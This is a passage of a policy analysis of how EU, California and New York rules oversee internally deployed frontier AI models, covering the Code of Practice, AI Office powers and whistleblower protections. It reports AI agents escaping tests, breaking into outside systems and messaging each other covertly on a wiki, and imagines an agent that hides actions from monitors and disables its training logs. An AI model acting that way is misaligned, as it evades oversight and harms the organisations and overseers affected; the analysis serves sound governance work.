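Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a company should estimate how much computing power it will use in total before it starts the large pre-training run, the main run that gives a model its general abilities. If the total will exceed 10^25 operations, a tenth of SB 53's threshold, the company has two weeks to notify the Commission, so the notice comes before the model exists. The company should include the estimate, to two significant figures, and the method behind it, but it does not have to say what it will use the model for.

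Suppose a company plans a run of this size on January 4 and intends to release the model on September 1. It must notify the Commission by January 18 and confirm its framework by February 15. It must then give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days. An established company will usually have a framework already and need only update it.

If the company's staff start using the model for everyday work in June, the Code does not require the company to evaluate it then, unless the company chose to make internal use one of its trigger points.

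Measure 1.2 lets a company base its trigger points on time, training compute, stages of development, who has access to the model, or what tools and permissions it has. The evaluations can be simple automated tests, which do not have to meet the Code's standards for rigor. If the results are worrying, the company must assess the model more thoroughly.

A well-chosen trigger would solve the problem of the coding model that changed every day in February while California received a summary of its January assessment. The company could test the model again whenever it gained a new permission, such as the ability to launch training runs. But permissions are only one of the Code's example triggers, and a company could instead test at fixed amounts of training compute. It would then miss a model that gained access to the cluster without further training. The company must describe and justify its choice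 in the framework, so the AI Office can at least see what it chose and why.

The most specific duties before release concern security. A company that signs the Code must keep a register of every device that stores an unreleased model's weights, encrypt the weights in storage and transit, and check at least every six months who has access to them. It can use other methods if they achieve the same objectives. The Code counts AI models as possible insider threats, alongside disgruntled employees, so the company must also run models in isolated environments and check training data for signs of tampering. These duties last until the company publishes the weights or securely deletes them, although a model is exempt while it is less capable than one anyone can download.

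Measure 4.2 may matter more for internal deployment. It allows a signatory to proceed with developing, releasing or using a model only if the signatory has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable, and the Code's definition of "use" includes use by the company itself. SB 53 has no such rule.

The code is less clear about when the company has to make this determination. Measure 4.2 could mean that a company must make it before its staff start using a model. But under Measure 1.2, the full assessment that supports the determination is due "at least before placing the model on the market", or earlier if other results call for it. A company could argue that its lighter tests are enough until then. In the example, staff might use the model from June to September based on automated tests alone.

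### What the Model Report adds

In the full assessment, the company identifies the model's systemic risks, analyzes each one, and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and repeats the assessment. Its evaluators must have access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, and must use methods that reduce the chance of a model hiding its abilities. Samwald and colleagues suggest at least 20 business days for most evaluations. Outside evaluators must also test the model, unless it is similar to one already found safe or the company cannot find anyone qualified.

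The results go into the Model Report, which the company must give to the AI Office by September 1. If the AI Office thinks the company is acting in good faith, it can accept an interim report and wait up to 15 more business days for the full one.

The report must explain why the company considers the model's risks acceptable. It must include all the evaluation results needed to understand those risks, with at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. It must also describe how the company has used the model so far, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models, and how it plans to develop the model over the next six months.

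This is far more than the summaries California receives, and it covers automated research directly. But in the example, the AI Office would learn in September about research the model had been doing since June. The report could help the office ask better questions about the next model, but it would come too late to affect the research already done.

### What the AI Office sees of an internal model

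Kwon and Casper conclude that if a model remains internal, European regulators will mainly see the company's framework. The Code requires the framework to give only a "high-level description" of the company's processes, and it requires the detailed Model Report only for models being placed on the market. Regulators might therefore learn about the company's policies and any eventual incidents, but not what an internal model can do.

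This account of the Code's timetable is accurate, but the gap is narrower when the internal model is closely related to a released one, and widest when it comes from a new pre-training run. The European Commission treats everything a company develops from one large pre-training run as the same model, and the Code's definition also includes versions with few or no safeguards. A Model Report on a released model should therefore describe the versions that staff use in-house. If the company keeps training the model and reserves a stronger version for its own researchers, it may have to update the report even though customers never get that version.

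There is also some tension in Kwon and Casper's argument. They accept that Recital 97 probably brings most internal models under the Act by treating them as placed on the market. If that is right, the Model Report should be due when staff get the system. Otherwise, the Code may not apply to a purely internal model at all, so the company would not owe the AI Office even a framework for it. Their description therefore best fits a model waiting for release.

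In practice, though, the company is the first to decide whether its internal use counts as placing a model on the market. If it decides that it doesn't, it will not send a report, and the AI Office may not know there is anything to dispute. The notice before training helps a little, since it reveals that a large model is coming. But the European Commission describes this notice as covering models "to be placed on the EU market", so a company could decide not to send one for a model it planned to use only internally.

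### Who decides when a model is safe enough?

The company sets its own limits on risk. For each systemic risk it identifies, it must normally define tiers based on what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be higher than any the model has reached. The company must justify the tiers, describe the safeguards it would need at each, and estimate when its models will reach the next tier. It must also leave a safety margin for errors, such as tests that underestimate a model's abilities.

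These requirements make an empty framework harder to write than under SB 53, but they do not specify where the limits go. For example, OpenAI's highest tier for loss of control requires both superhuman ability and stealth, but another company could require only one of them. Kwon and Casper add that a company could describe its internal environment as low-risk and apply weaker safeguards there.

*How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims* (Martino Lena, 2026) objects that companies decide what "safe" means, which evaluations are conclusive and when to stop testing without having to disclose these as decisions. It proposes a public taxonomy that would make the choices visible without telling companies which ones to make. The Code already partly does this, because signatories must keep a record of their key decisions on risk and show it to the AI Office on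 request, but the public does not see that record.

The company also decides when its earlier safety case no longer holds. It must update its Model Report if it has "reasonable grounds to believe" that its justification has been "materially undermined". The Code's examples include further training, new tools, a change in how the company uses the model, and a serious incident or near miss. Kwon and Casper object, as they do to SB 53, that many small changes could add up without a reassessment.

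The Code partly addresses this. In the Model Report, the company must list the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would fail. If the company wrote that a model was safe because the model could not launch training runs, and later gave the model that ability, it would have trouble calling the change immaterial. The company must also update the reports for its most capable models on the market at least every six months, with some exceptions, so small changes cannot accumulate indefinitely. But a model without a Model Report has neither the list nor the six-month deadline, and these are the models for which Kwon and Casper's objection matters most.

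In November 2026, The Future Society and other groups wrote to EU leaders that the most demanding obligations depend on what companies declare about themselves (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). They want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and evaluation results. Such checks would help more with false claims than with a company that reported its results honestly but set its tiers too high.

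### Who has signed?

As of September 2026, the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI. Euronews (2025) reported about 26 when the Commission first announced the signatories. A company can withdraw at any time.

xAI announced in July 2025 that it would sign only the Safety and Security chapter, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). TechInformed reported that xAI criticized the rest of the Code as "overreach". This makes little difference to internal deployment, because the chapter xAI signed is the one that covers systemic risk.

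Meta refused to sign any part of the Code. Euronews reported that Meta complained the Code would hold back innovation and that European AI policy was on the wrong course. No major Chinese developer is listed as a signatory either.

A company that refuses to sign the Code must still follow the Act. If its model has systemic risk, it must evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure, and it can be fined for failing to do so. It does not have to meet the Code's specific requirements, such as the four-week deadline for a framework and the prescribed contents of a Model Report.

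According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that doesn't follow the Code must report its measures to the AI Office and should explain how they satisfy the Act, for instance by comparing them with the Code's. It may also get more requests for information and for access to its models "throughout the entire model lifecycle". Meta could therefore face more questions about its unreleased models than the companies that signed the Code.

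The AI Office seems to treat the Code as the standard for everyone. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, writes that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on August 24, 2026. The requests showed that it expected companies either to have signed the Code or to be complying with its three chapters in another way.

### Does "the entire model lifecycle" settle the matter?

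The Code repeatedly requires measures "along the entire model lifecycle", which could suggest that it covers internal models even if the Act's definitions do not. Samwald and colleagues write that the lifecycle includes development before a model reaches the market. *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, a summary on artificialintelligenceact.eu, concludes that these obligations apply from the start of pre-training once a model qualifies as general-purpose.

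A code of practice cannot extend the law it implements. The European Commission itself describes the Code as guidance that helps companies meet their duties under the Act without "creating new ones" or "extending existing ones". Where the Act defines a term, that definition also prevails over any other reading of the Code. The Code therefore cannot cover the research models that the Act's definition excludes.

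The reply is right about the law, because the lifecycle determines how long a company's duties last for a model the Act covers, not which models the Act covers. Even the Code's passage about early development refers to what happens "before and after a model has been placed on the market", which implies that the company will eventually place it there.

The phrase still matters in practice, because a company rarely knows at the start of a training run that it will never sell the result. If it skipped the early evaluations and then decided to release the model, it would be too late to test the earlier versions or to secure weights that someone had already copied. A company that might release a model therefore has good reason to follow the Code from the start. A company that decides at the start to use a model only for its own research has much less reason, unless it expects the AI Office to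 treat that research as placing the model on the market.

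## What can the EU AI Office find out that US states cannot?

The EU AI Office can make a company answer questions and can run its own tests on the company's model. If the company refuses or gives misleading answers, the Commission can fine it. The frontier AI laws in California and New York give their agencies no comparable powers. But companies must regularly send the states summaries about internal use without being asked, and the AI Office does not get these.

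### The AI Office's powers

The powers took effect on August 2, 2026, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). Until then, the Commission depended on companies to cooperate voluntarily. OpenAI gave it access to a new model that spring, but a Commission spokesperson could only promise to secure access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos "if needed" after August, as IAPP reported.

Article 91 lets the Commission ask the provider of a general-purpose model for the documents that the Act requires it to keep, and for any other information needed to check its compliance with the Act. The request must state its purpose, specify the information and set a deadline.

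Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate a model after consulting the AI Board, which represents the member states. It can do so only if the answers it got under Article 91 were insufficient to judge compliance, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk at EU level. It can request access through an API (the interface that other software uses to run a model) or by other technical means, including access to source code. The Commission can also appoint independent experts to do the evaluation.

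An evaluation of this kind would show what a model can do, but much of the danger of internal use comes from how a company uses it. Take the coding agent that engineers in Dublin use to build their company's next model. By testing the agent's model, the AI Office might learn that the agent can hide its actions from a monitor. It would not learn whether the company runs a monitor or who reads the alerts. It would need documents for that, and would have to trust that they were complete. The law firm Orrick (2024) looked to competition law for lessons on how the Commission might investigate AI companies. The Commission can search a company's offices in competition cases, but not under Articles 91 to 93.

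Article 93 allows the Commission to request three kinds of measures. It can ask a provider to comply with the basic duties that apply to all general-purpose models. It can ask for safeguards if an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk at EU level. It can also ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but this is of little use if the model hasn't been released.

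For internal models, the request for safeguards is the most useful of these. For example, the Commission could ask the company to remove the Dublin agent's permission to launch training runs. But the Commission would first have to evaluate the model and find evidence of a risk to the EU as a whole, and the company might replace the model before the evaluation ended.

The company could also offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding. A binding promise to monitor all of an agent's tool use would be much harder to abandon than one in a voluntary safety policy, because the company could not change it alone.

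Article 101 lets the Commission fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover for breaking its duties under the Act, ignoring a request, giving an incorrect or incomplete answer, refusing access to a model, or failing to carry out a measure. The Commission must show that the company acted intentionally or negligently, and must let it respond before imposing the fine. Because a misleading answer is punishable by itself, a company that concealed an internal model from the AI Office would risk a fine even if the model was harmless.

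All of these powers apply to providers of models that the Act covers. A company could refuse to answer questions about an unreleased model by arguing that the Act does not cover it, and a court might have to settle that dispute before the AI Office learned anything.

### What the states receive

| | EU AI Office | California's OES | New York's office (from January 2027) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular summaries on internal use | No | Yes | Yes |
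| Incident reports | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Registration | Notice of each model above the computing threshold | None | Statement from each large developer |
| Power to demand more information | Yes | None in SB 53 | Can consider new reporting rules |
| Power to test a model | Yes | None in SB 53 | None in the RAISE Act |
| Ways to verify a company's claims | Documents and its own tests | None in SB 53 | Comparison with the company's other filings |

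SB 53 requires OES to receive documents and protect them. If a company sent a one-paragraph summary, OES could ask for the assessment behind it, but the company could decline. The law also gives OES no way to check whether the assessment was any good. New York's office could use its rulemaking power to demand fuller summaries, but it still could not check for itself whether they were accurate.

California's system does have an advantage over Europe's, because companies must send summaries whether or not anyone at OES knows about the model. The AI Office mostly has to ask companies for information until the Model Report is due.

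The quarterly summaries that OES receives would help the AI Office decide what to ask, and a power to test models, which the AI Office has, would let OES check what companies tell it. But SB 53's limits on who may see the summaries would probably stop OES from forwarding them to the AI Office.

### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests three weeks after its powers took effect. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) reported that they went to more than 30 companies and were a preliminary step before any formal investigation. The safety inquiry was smaller than that number suggests. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, which interviewed Commissioner Virkkunen that week, the 30 or so companies had to explain how they comply with copyright rules, while the safety questions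 went to some developers of the most advanced models. Virkkunen did not name those developers. She said the Commission had not asked every provider because it was already in close contact with some of them.

Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission's safety questions covered how companies protect their models, mainly from theft by people or AI. They also covered how much access outside evaluators get, what companies do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after its release. As she described them, none of the questions was about how a company's own staff use an unreleased model, although the answers on security might cover such models.

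Mätzler reports that each request was titled "Simple request for information". If a company does not answer, the Commission can send a second request, and Euractiv reported that the company risks a fine if it ignores that one too. A company could therefore gain some time by ignoring the first request.

On October 9, dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported that the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic after the cyberattacks by their models. In a speech in Dublin five days later, Virkkunen announced that the AI Office "has started enforcing these rules", as Constantin reported, but she did not name any companies. Euronews reported the same day that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, and that the AI Office had sent its requests because it found those documents insufficient.

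That judgment alone does not allow the AI Office to test the companies' models for compliance. Under Article 92, it can do so only if the answers to a formal request are insufficient, and the earlier documents were voluntary. The replies to the October requests therefore matter more legally than those documents.

By late November, the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices in response. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor, according to Uuk. On December 6, the Commission was still assessing the replies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cited a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open as early as that month.

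Almost 15 weeks had passed since the AI Office sent its first requests, and OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra in that time. The AI Office may become faster, because it was using new powers on a difficult case, but an internal model can do a great deal of research in 15 weeks.

### How would a regulator know what to ask?

The powers in Articles 91 to 93 are useful only if the AI Office knows there is something to ask about. Critics see this as circular, because a regulator must know that an internal model exists before requesting information about it, but may need that information to learn that the model exists. Kwon and Casper's point that regulators cannot independently discover internal systems leads to the same problem.

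The AI Office does not have to know about a model to ask about it, as long as it knows about the company, and there are few frontier AI companies. It could ask each one to list every unreleased model above the Act's computing threshold that its staff in the EU use, and what they use it for. A company might object that Article 91 concerns information about a particular model. The AI Office could answer that it cannot check whether the company has met its duties without knowing which models the company has.

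The requests so far support a weaker version of the objection, that regulators tend to ask about what is already public. The August questions were general, but they came a few weeks after a series of widely reported break-ins. The October requests concerned two incidents that had already been in the news, OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face and the access that an Anthropic model gained to three outside organizations.

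Other incidents suggest that a regulator can miss a lot. In May, OpenAI models escaped from a test and interacted with RubyGems, a public repository of software for the Ruby programming language. According to Soares, the Commission later acknowledged that OpenAI had not filed a report that the Act required. OpenAI's agents also spent two months on an abandoned German-language wiki, where they wrote about 18,000 posts and passed messages to one another. Outside researchers revealed this activity. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* reported that OpenAI did file a report with the EU, but that the Commission would not disclose when.

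Both incidents are evidence that a duty to report is a poor substitute for a regulator that can investigate for itself. They don't show that the Commission's new powers have failed, because they began before August, when it could first fine anyone for staying silent. Bot Mutiny reports that members of the Act's Scientific Panel, independent experts who advise the AI Office, also warned Virkkunen in October that many incidents may go unreported.

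Voluntary disclosure can also leave out the most useful facts. Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, points out that OpenAI published a detailed report on the Hugging Face break-in although the law didn't require it to. But outside experts found that OpenAI staff had noticed agents communicating in unexpected ways as early as May and had let training continue. The commentary notes that OpenAI's report didn't mention this.

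The Commission partly avoided this circularity by asking about the number of incidents. It started from two publicly known incidents and asked about any others, which it did not need to know about in advance. If either company left one out, it would risk a fine for an incomplete answer.

However, a company could answer that question fully without mentioning the agent in Dublin, which has never broken into anything. The AI Office is evidently interested in such agents. The European Commission convened a special meeting of the Scientific Panel on October 9 to discuss loss of control, the difficulty of monitoring models, and recursive self-improvement. In November, the AI Office presented another advisory body with a review of technical developments that, according to Uuk, covered the automation of AI research. But the Commission has not publicly described asking companies which unreleased models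 do their research.

The AI Office has other ways to learn about a hidden model. The Scientific Panel can formally alert it to systemic risks, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) explains, and can ask the Commission to request information the panel needs for its work. The Office has also opened channels for complaints, for whistleblowers, and for companies that build products on other companies' models. Most of these people, other than the company's own employees, would know little about a model that had never been used outside the company.

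### Subpoenas

Defenders of the state laws can reply that OES does not need investigative powers because attorneys general already have them. An attorney general can subpoena documents and witnesses while investigating a possible violation, before filing a lawsuit, and California has used this power with OpenAI. California's courts allow state investigations based on mere suspicion, or just to make sure that nobody is breaking the law, the same standard the US Supreme Court applied to federal agencies in *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950).

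A subpoena has one advantage over a request under Article 91. An attorney general investigating unfair business practices does not have to show that a company placed a model on the market, so the company cannot avoid answering by keeping the model in-house. The attorney general could also ask for the full assessment behind a summary that OES received.

In practice, though, American investigators have also acted after incidents became public. On August 4, after the Hugging Face break-in, state attorneys general (2026) wrote to OpenAI that it might have violated state and federal law, including consumer-protection and data-privacy statutes. They asked it to preserve all relevant documents. The letter was a request rather than a subpoena, and it concerned an incident that OpenAI had already confirmed. On October 14, the Federal Trade Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal demands for documents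 about safety incidents, according to an Axios report that Bot Mutiny summarized.

Subpoenas work well for finding out what went wrong but poorly for routine supervision, since an attorney general would not normally send one every quarter to check whether a company's models had changed. They also produce documents and testimony, while Article 92 lets officials run their own tests. A state that sued could ask the court for access to a model, but that would take longer and the company could fight it.

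### Who would do the work?

The AI Office has more technical staff than one might expect of a new regulator, but far fewer than the companies it supervises. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put the evaluation unit at 36 people. Pisonero Hernández reported that 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, the New York Times also found about 40 people in the safety unit in September and reported that shortages of staff and money had hampered enforcement. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, complained that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like.

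Forty people can read the replies from a few frontier companies, but they would have more trouble testing several models at once, especially if each company changed its models every few weeks. The AI Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing, and it can draw on the 60 members of the Scientific Panel. The panel has expertise on internal deployment because one member, Charlotte Stix, led the writing of *AI Behind Closed Doors*. But most panel members have other jobs, mainly at universities.

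OES is in a weaker position because its main work is preparing for disasters such as wildfires and earthquakes, and SB 53 does not require it to employ anyone who could evaluate a model. New York's office will belong to a department that supervises banks and insurers, which should help it recognize an evasive filing. The office will have less use for people who can test AI models unless it gets the power to test them. Attorneys general have experienced investigators and can hire technical experts for a particular case, but they have many other laws to enforce.

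The EU is trying to expand its capacity to evaluate models. In July, Virkkunen announced that it would seek outside help with evaluations, especially for cybersecurity, aiming to have this running by 2027 (*Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen*). Tests of how well a model can do AI research are expensive and require different skills, so the AI Office may have to rely on independent experts for those even then.

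## How much can whistleblowers reveal about internal use?

Customers can't discover faults in a model that is used only in-house, so the people who work with it may be the only ones who know that an agent is launching training runs or that nobody reads its logs. Regulators can ask a company for documents, and an employee could tell them which ones to ask for.

### What SB 53 protects

SB 53 added a chapter on whistleblowers to California's Labor Code. It bars frontier developers from retaliating against a "covered employee" who discloses certain information, or using a policy or contract to prevent the disclosure. A covered employee is one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents", according to AGORA's copy of the text.

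The employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the company has violated SB 53 or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk. The definition of catastrophic risk includes risks from developing and using a model, so an employee can report a danger from a model the company has never released.

SB 53 protects disclosures to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over the employee, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. It does not explicitly protect disclosures to the press, even when the danger is imminent, as LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out.

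California's AI law can protect covered employees who report problems before anyone is hurt. They may report a catastrophic risk, which is a risk of future harm, or a company's violation of its own framework, which can happen without hurting anyone. San Francisco Public Press' *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025) is therefore too pessimistic in concluding that the law mostly protects employees only after someone has been hurt. Most types of critical safety incident do require harm, but that definition determines who counts as a covered employee, not what they may report.

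The law requires an employee to have only reasonable cause, not proof, but the employee must still connect the problem to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Tracy Rosenberg of the advocacy group Oakland Privacy told the Public Press that an employee would need "a crystal ball" to prove how much damage a risk would cause. LawAI worries that people who cannot estimate the harm will stay silent.

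A large frontier developer must also run an internal channel through which covered employees can report anonymously. It must update the employee who made a report every month on its investigation. Every quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except that it need not share a report with anyone accused in it.

Employees can use this channel if they believe in good faith that something is wrong, but they are protected against retaliation only if they have reasonable cause for that belief. LawAI notes that someone with a sincere but poorly supported suspicion could therefore use the channel properly, lose their anonymity, and have no claim under this part of the law. Nothing explicitly stops a company from trying to identify the sender, which could be easy if only ten people work with the model.

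An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. Once the employee shows that the disclosure contributed to a dismissal, for example, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. A court can order temporary relief while the case continues, and an appeal does not suspend the order. Greenberg Traurig (2025) advises employers that employees can claim damages for any harm, but according to a critique in Tech Policy Press, the law lacks compensatory damages. The new chapter mentions only attorney's fees and court orders as remedies, but it preserves those available under other state laws.

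### Three people who notice the same problem

Suppose a company promises in its SB 53 framework to suspend any agent that tampers with its logs until the safety team has reviewed the agent. An internal research agent switches off the log of its training runs, and managers keep the agent running to meet a deadline. An evaluator on the safety team, an engineer who runs the research agents, and a contractor who reads the logs all notice.

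The evaluator is almost certainly a covered employee and can report the broken promise to the attorney general. Reporting the danger would be harder, because the evaluator would need reasonable cause to connect a missing log to a catastrophe. Even then, the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when a company has not broken the law, according to LawAI.

The engineer's status is less certain. LawAI thinks the definition probably includes most employees whose work relates to AI safety in some way, but a court could limit it to the safety team. The engineer's job is to get research done, although keeping the agents under control may be part of it.

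The engineer probably doesn't need to win that argument. California's general whistleblower law, Labor Code section 1102.5, protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of law to a government agency or to someone in the company with authority to deal with it. Under SB 53, employees who are not "covered" keep this right for violations of SB 53 itself. A large frontier developer violates SB 53 when it breaks its own framework, so the engineer can safely report that managers ignored the promise to suspend the agent. The engineer could also report it to OES, which is a government agency, though not on SB 53's own list of recipients.

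This protection depends on what the company has promised in its framework, and a vague framework gives staff less to report. If the company had promised only to respond to log tampering "as appropriate", the engineer would have a much weaker case that the managers' decision was a violation. If the framework didn't mention logs, the engineer might have no violation to report and would have to qualify as a covered employee to report the danger.

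OpenAI's SB 53 framework is separate from its Preparedness Framework, which creates a similar difficulty. An OpenAI engineer who reported a breach of the Preparedness Framework would need reasonable cause to believe that the breach was also illegal.

The contractor has the least protection, since neither SB 53 nor the general law covers contractors. Early drafts of SB 53 did, and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists the removal of contractors among the changes that addressed opponents' concerns. A contractor who works full-time for one company might persuade a court that the job is employment, and Greenberg Traurig warns companies that California defines "employee" broadly. But the contractor wouldn't know whether that argument worked until after reporting.

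Sunny Gandhi of Encode, which co-sponsored the bill, defended the narrower protections to the Public Press. He said that covering too many people would increase the number who might use the protections unfairly, and that the companies wanted to protect their trade secrets. Protecting trade secrets is a reasonable concern with disclosures to the press, but a weaker one with confidential reports to the attorney general. The Public Press also found that federal laws for aviation, cars and railroads protect contractors who report safety hazards. Leaving contractors out matters more in AI because, according to LawAI, frontier companies often use them to test models for safety.

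### Protection outside California

| Law | Does it protect contractors? | Does it protect reports of dangers that break no law? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | No | Only catastrophic risks, and only for covered employees | In force |
| California's general law | No | No | In force |
| New York's general law | Yes | Yes | In force |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | Yes | No, although it covers attempts to evade the law | Covers the Act since August 2026 |
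| Federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Yes | Yes | A bill as of August 2026 |

New York's RAISE Act relies on the state's existing whistleblower law, which protects people who report a "substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". LawAI notes that significant harm to one person can be enough. So if the contractor worked in New York, they could report the agent as a danger without finding a broken promise or predicting 50 deaths.

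In the EU, the Whistleblower Directive has protected people who report violations of the AI Act since August 2, 2026. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, it covers contractors, suppliers, job applicants and former workers as well as employees, if EU law governs the working relationship. They can report to the company first or go straight to an authority. They can also go public if an authority fails to respond in time or they reasonably believe the public is in imminent danger, although member states apply this option differently.

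The same guide says it is unclear whether the Directive protects someone who reports a risk that comes only from internal deployment. This uncertainty should matter less for a whistleblower than for the AI Office, because the Office has to establish that the Act applies before it can fine a company, whereas a whistleblower needs only reasonable grounds to believe a violation has occurred. An engineer in Dublin who uses an unreleased agent to build a commercial model could cite Recital 97 and the Commission's guidelines as grounds for that belief.

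The AI Office also has a reporting channel. According to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, anyone with a professional connection to a provider of general-purpose models can report anonymously and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox. The Office should give feedback within three months, or six in exceptional cases, according to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. An engineer in San Francisco on an American contract could presumably use the channel too, but would not normally have the Directive's protection against retaliation.

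The United States has no federal whistleblower law written for AI companies. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, and in June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill. A draft of the broader Great American AI Act has its own version. All three were still proposals on August 20, when *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) urged Congress to strengthen them.

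Grassley's bill would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report a substantial and specific danger, and it sets no minimum number of deaths. But Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, identify gaps that matter for internal use. The only legal violations the bill covers are those of federal law, so it would not protect the engineer's report that the company had broken its SB 53 framework unless the report also described a danger. The whistleblower may also have to show that the company failed to "appropriately respond" to that danger, a term the bill does not define. The bill also leaves out people who work for an outside testing organization, because the AI company does not employ them.

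Federal securities law already offers whistleblowers some protection. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees of publicly traded companies who report fraud against shareholders, and Gitau and colleagues note that the Supreme Court has extended it to employees of those companies' contractors. The act could protect someone at Google or Meta who reported that the company had misled investors about an internal model's risks, but it would not protect someone who thought the model was dangerous and believed investors had been told the truth.

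### What employees have disclosed

The largest public statement by AI employees so far is the July 2026 letter *Pacing the Frontier*, which called for tools to slow automated AI development. A copy of the list in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) showed 1,134 signatories on July 28, including 533 at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. A week later, Congressman Josh Gottheimer put the number at more than 1,300 (*Gottheimer Supports "Pacing the Frontier" Petition*, 2026).

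The open letter from frontier lab employees was a policy appeal for slower development rather than whistleblowing. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by thezvi, records that Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist signed it and that Anthropic publicly endorsed it. The letter is good evidence that people who build these systems worry about automated research. But a regulator could not learn from it which models were doing the research or what permissions they had.

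Even so, 267 of the 1,134 signatories, almost a quarter, withheld their names. If that many people wanted anonymity to support a letter that industry leaders had signed, fewer would probably be willing to accuse their own managers of breaking the law.

In September, the researcher Jacob Coxon, who had signed the letter, resigned from Anthropic and wrote on social media that neither it nor OpenAI, his former employer, was "acting responsibly". *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reports that two serving Anthropic employees publicly supported parts of his account. One of them, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science, wrote that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. These were serious admissions, but they concerned the companies' general direction rather than their use of any particular internal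 model.

The case closest to the engineer's is a lawsuit that Devin Kim filed in June 2026. Kim led research tools at xAI, including a platform researchers used to study training experiments. He alleges in his complaint, Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight's *Kim v. xAI and SpaceX* (2026), that xAI fired him on September 15, 2025, for raising safety concerns. The firing came two weeks before California's governor signed SB 53, so Kim relies on the general whistleblower law and must show that he reasonably believed he was reporting violations of other laws, such as those on weapons and consumer protection.

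Most of Kim's concerns were about Grok, xAI's public chatbot, but the complaint also alleges that a co-founder misrepresented a coding model in August 2025 to avoid testing that EU rules required. Outsiders would have been unlikely to discover this by using the model. If the allegation is true, the public learned of it about ten months later, and only because an employee lost his job and sued.

No disclosure through SB 53's channels appears to have become public by early December 2026. Employees may still have used them, since their reports are exempt from California's Public Records Act. Starting in January 2027, the attorney general must produce annual reports with anonymized information about employees' disclosures. Those reports may show whether employees use the law, but they could combine complaints about internal models with complaints about released ones.

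### The cost of speaking up

In 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in OpenAI equity by refusing to sign an agreement never to criticize the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage and later dropped such terms, but equity still gives employees a strong reason to stay quiet. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported median pay of about $557,000 a year for Anthropic's engineers, with 44% to 57% of it in equity. They add that many AI workers depend on their employer for a visa, so losing a job could also mean leaving the country.

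California's labor commissioner can fine a company up to $10,000 per violation for retaliating, which is less than an engineer at a frontier AI company can earn in a week. A lawsuit could cost the company far more, but the employee would have to find another job while waiting for the result, and competitors that had read about the case might be reluctant to hire them.

People also stay silent for reasons other than fear. The OpenAI staff who noticed their agents' unexpected communication in May 2026 may not have realized how serious it was. Coxon said people at Anthropic understood the risks but felt "locked in a race". Whistleblower laws work best when managers are hiding something that employees consider unacceptable, and are less useful when both groups know about a risk and have decided to accept it.

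In 2026, the public learned about escaped AI agents mostly from the AI companies, the organizations the agents attacked, and outside researchers. That year's public record therefore gives little support to the claim that whistleblowers are the main source of information about internal use. But those agents had left the companies' systems. If an agent only sabotages training runs on a company's own cluster, an employee may be the only person able to warn a regulator.

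An employee has to see what happened before reporting it. A person who launches every training run will probably notice an unexplained one, but someone who supervises hundreds of agents may see only the summaries that the agents write. As companies automate more of their research, fewer employees may know enough about it to blow the whistle.

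## Did the break-ins by AI agents in 2026 have to be reported?

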